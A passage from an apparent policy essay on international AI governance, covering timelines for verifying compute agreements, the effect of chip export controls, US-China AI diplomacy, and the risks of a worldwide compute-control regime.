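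Most of the fifteen years passed before governments wanted the rules, and writing them then took about a year. If an AI crisis makes governments want a treaty, diplomats could probably draft one in a year too, but engineers might not be able to build a way to check compliance that quickly. A crisis also doesn't guarantee a full set of rules, since India's test led to only a partial regime.

### How long it would take to verify an AI agreement

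Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Baker and colleagues divide it into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country used its chips as it declared, and that the resulting models obey the rules. They also have to confirm that known data centers aren't being used for anything else on a large scale, and that the country isn't hiding other large clusters.

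The same paper describes six largely independent ways to make these checks. Chips could keep secure records of what they compute. Devices attached to the network could sample the data that chips exchange, and power meters could show whether chips are using more power than the declared jobs require. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who might reveal it. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the work.

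Records kept by the chips themselves would reveal the most but are also the easiest to get wrong. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues assume an H100 costs $30,000, so replacing four million of them would cost $120 billion.

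Baker and colleagues rank these methods by readiness but give no dates. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. One scheme would install simple monitoring hardware in data centers and build a separate data center that both sides trust, where they could test each other's records without exposing secrets. The estimate assumes difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites, so an agreement that could tolerate more cheating might be possible sooner. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years.

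*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty possible methods and gives a somewhat later date for the most demanding ones. A meter built into each chip could count its calculations, but no working prototype exists. Ansari uses an estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and four more years to get them into enough of the world's chips, a total of five and a half to eight years.

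The four-year estimate for spreading the new chips depends on how fast the industry grows. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the change would supply about a sixth of the total after two years and under 3% after four. If a treaty also limited chip production, the old chips would remain a large share for much longer, and inspectors would have to find them or fit them with monitors.

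Ansari also warns that governments can insist on such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. This leverage erodes by about 2032 in the paper's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in its optimistic one. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, chip meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, so there is little room for delay. These dates are rough because the ratings and scenarios are one author's judgment.

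Inspectors could visit data centers and read their electricity meters as soon as governments let them in. They could confirm that a data center is switched off, but not that a running one is serving customers instead of training a stronger model. Software that analyzes power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. With today's methods, governments would therefore have to agree to something crude, such as turning chips off, or accept a real risk of cheating.

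Researchers have also made some progress on checking models without exposing company secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. They inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data, so each side saw the result without seeing the other's data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this method at scale today, but he wouldn't trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years.

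### Whether restrictions buy enough time

Restrictions only have to cover the work that remains on a treaty when a dangerous capability would otherwise have arrived, not the whole effort to make one. Suppose that the capability would arrive in January 2030 without restrictions, and that each of the projects below starts in January 2027.

| Project | Time needed | Finished | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
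| A disclosure law as fast as California's | 2 years 9 months | October 2029 | None |
| Verifying data center computing, by Harack and colleagues' estimate | 5 years | January 2032 | 2 years |
| Meters in enough of the world's chips, by the estimate Ansari uses | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to January 2035 | 2.5 to 5 years |
| A treaty as fast as the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 11 years 5 months | June 2038 | 8 years 5 months |

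The chip controls of the past four years have probably delayed China's best models by six months at most, and they haven't slowed the frontier at all. A US cap on American developers could slow the frontier by about a year. Neither delay would be long enough in this example. If the dangerous capability were due in January 2031 instead, the one-year delay would give engineers just enough time to finish a system for verifying data center computing. How much a short delay helps therefore depends on how close the preparations are to completion.

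A worldwide cap on training could delay frontier AI by several years, long enough to finish most of these projects but not a slow treaty. Governments would want good verification before they agreed to a cap, but they could start with inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence, and add better methods as engineers finish them. The early years would then depend on a good deal of trust, or on each side's confidence that its spies would notice a large violation.

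Governments can also start work on verification before they agree on anything else. For example, according to Harack and colleagues, new ways of checking missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Verification research costs little compared with AI development. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for work on one of the main hardware proposals.

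### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

Supporters of chip controls can argue that a country with a large lead can slow down without waiting for its rival to agree. They can also argue that the lead gives the rival a reason to sign an agreement, because a country that is far behind and short of chips gains more from a limit on the leader than it gives up. tomsmilton's post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* quotes Amodei saying that he would like five to ten years, but that adversaries are building the same technology "at a similar pace" and an enforceable mutual slowdown would be very hard to get.

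Controls can also reduce the number of countries that have to sign an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states. If only a few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model, an agreement among them covers nearly all the danger. This is a better argument for keeping chips out of uncooperative smaller countries than for denying chips to China, which would have to sign anyway.

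The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits it can check. Baker and colleagues note that a seller who could verify how buyers use its chips wouldn't need to ban sales to whole countries. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a bargain of this kind.

But China may not value the offer much. Beijing has kept Chinese companies from getting hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. China would also have to believe the relief would last. The United States left the Iran agreement after three years, and it reversed its position on H20 sales to China within three months.

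Early nuclear diplomacy gives some reason to doubt that a technological lead produces agreement. In 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may prefer to negotiate later, from a stronger position. These are only two cases, and much else changed between 1946 and 1972, including how much each side knew about the other's weapons.

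### What China has said and done

Chinese officials have objected to the chip controls from the start. In October 2022 a foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its technological dominance. A year later President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for international cooperation on AI risks and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI, the Chinese side complained about the restrictions again.

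China has continued to talk and make small agreements despite the complaints. In November 2024, two years after American chip controls took effect, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Xi met President Trump in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Judging by these public statements, China is not obviously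 more reluctant than the US to discuss the danger.

The summit shows that chip controls and talks on AI safety can coexist. It is much weaker evidence of whether China would accept limits on its own AI while the controls last. A channel for reporting incidents requires neither side to give anything up, and Wu says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The summit also took place while Washington was allowing some H200 sales and before it restricted rented compute in November, so it doesn't show how China negotiates under the tightest controls.

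The same summit showed that China can apply pressure too. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and at the time of the summit the White House was still trying to restore shipments to an appropriate level. If China responds to tighter chip controls in the same way, the two governments may spend their meetings bargaining over restrictions instead of discussing safety.

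### Whether denial makes a rival harder to monitor

Opponents of denial also argue that it would make a later agreement harder to check. When one foreign company supplies most of a country's AI chips, its sales records give inspectors a good idea of how many the country has. A country that makes its own chips can keep that number secret. The United States would also have little reason to trust monitoring features in chips designed by a Chinese company and made in a Chinese factory. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the hardest problems for verification that relies on the chips themselves.

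Export controls create another obstacle to an AI agreement by encouraging smuggling. The agreement would probably begin with each country declaring its large computing clusters. Chinese companies would have to admit to owning smuggled chips, and might expose their suppliers to American prosecution. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date, but the United States would then be forgiving violations it had spent years trying to punish. China might also suspect that American inspectors were looking for export violations, or for targets to attack.

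Ending the controls would only partly solve these serious problems, because China was building its own chip industry before 2022 and would probably continue. Its chips could also be easier to count than this argument implies. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips with circuits finer than 14 nanometers in 2023. Such factories are very hard to hide, so inspectors who could watch them would learn a lot about how many new chips were being made. Power meters and network devices outside the chips would also work even if inspectors didn't trust the chipmakers.

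Restrictions probably make it easier for the leading country to slow down alone and somewhat harder to reach an agreement that both sides trust. They are more likely to help an agreement if the government imposing them says what it would accept in return for lifting them and starts working with its rival on verification while they are still in place.

### Who would control a worldwide compute regime

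A worldwide regime strong enough to stop dangerous AI might itself be dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Under this plan, chips could have built-in limits on how much they compute and need a license to keep running. Governments would also track advanced chips, check buyers' identities and limit production.

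Critics object that whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, an official who can switch off chips could ruin a company, silence an opposition movement or cripple another country. A government that already wanted to avoid elections could use the system to stay in power permanently. Inspectors can monitor uranium at a nuclear power plant without watching the households that use its electricity, but checking what AI chips are doing can mean checking on the people who use them.

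One reply is that the rules could apply only to very large users. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out ordinary businesses and home computers. This works well at first, but the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. They doubt that any regime could hold back a given capability forever. They would use the delay to prepare defenses, and they treat limiting chip production and research as a way to gain more time that has serious drawbacks.

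Better technology could also protect privacy. A test could run on a company's model inside a secure data center and release only a yes or no. That would keep inspectors from reading everyone's data, but it wouldn't stop a government from choosing tests that serve its own interests.

Governments could also divide the power. The IAEA can report that a country has broken the rules, but it can't shut down a reactor. An AI agency could likewise have the right to inspect but no ability to switch anything off. If a regime needed an off-switch, several governments could each hold part of the key, so none could use it alone. Ansari reports that nobody has worked out this idea in detail and rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Countries without large data centers or chip factories would also have little influence over how the others used their shared power.

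The strongest reply may be that unrestricted AI could also concentrate power. Harack raises the possibility that superintelligence would give the state that controls it a decisive and permanent military advantage. Someone who thinks this is likely could accept a fairly intrusive regime as the smaller danger, but the argument is weaker for someone who thinks it unlikely, because the regime would certainly give a government power while the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen.

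The risk of abuse is a much weaker objection to export controls or visits to data centers than to chips that a distant authority can turn off. But the more intrusive measures could also keep a worldwide limit in place longest, so a government that wants the limit to last ten years instead of one has to take that risk much more seriously.
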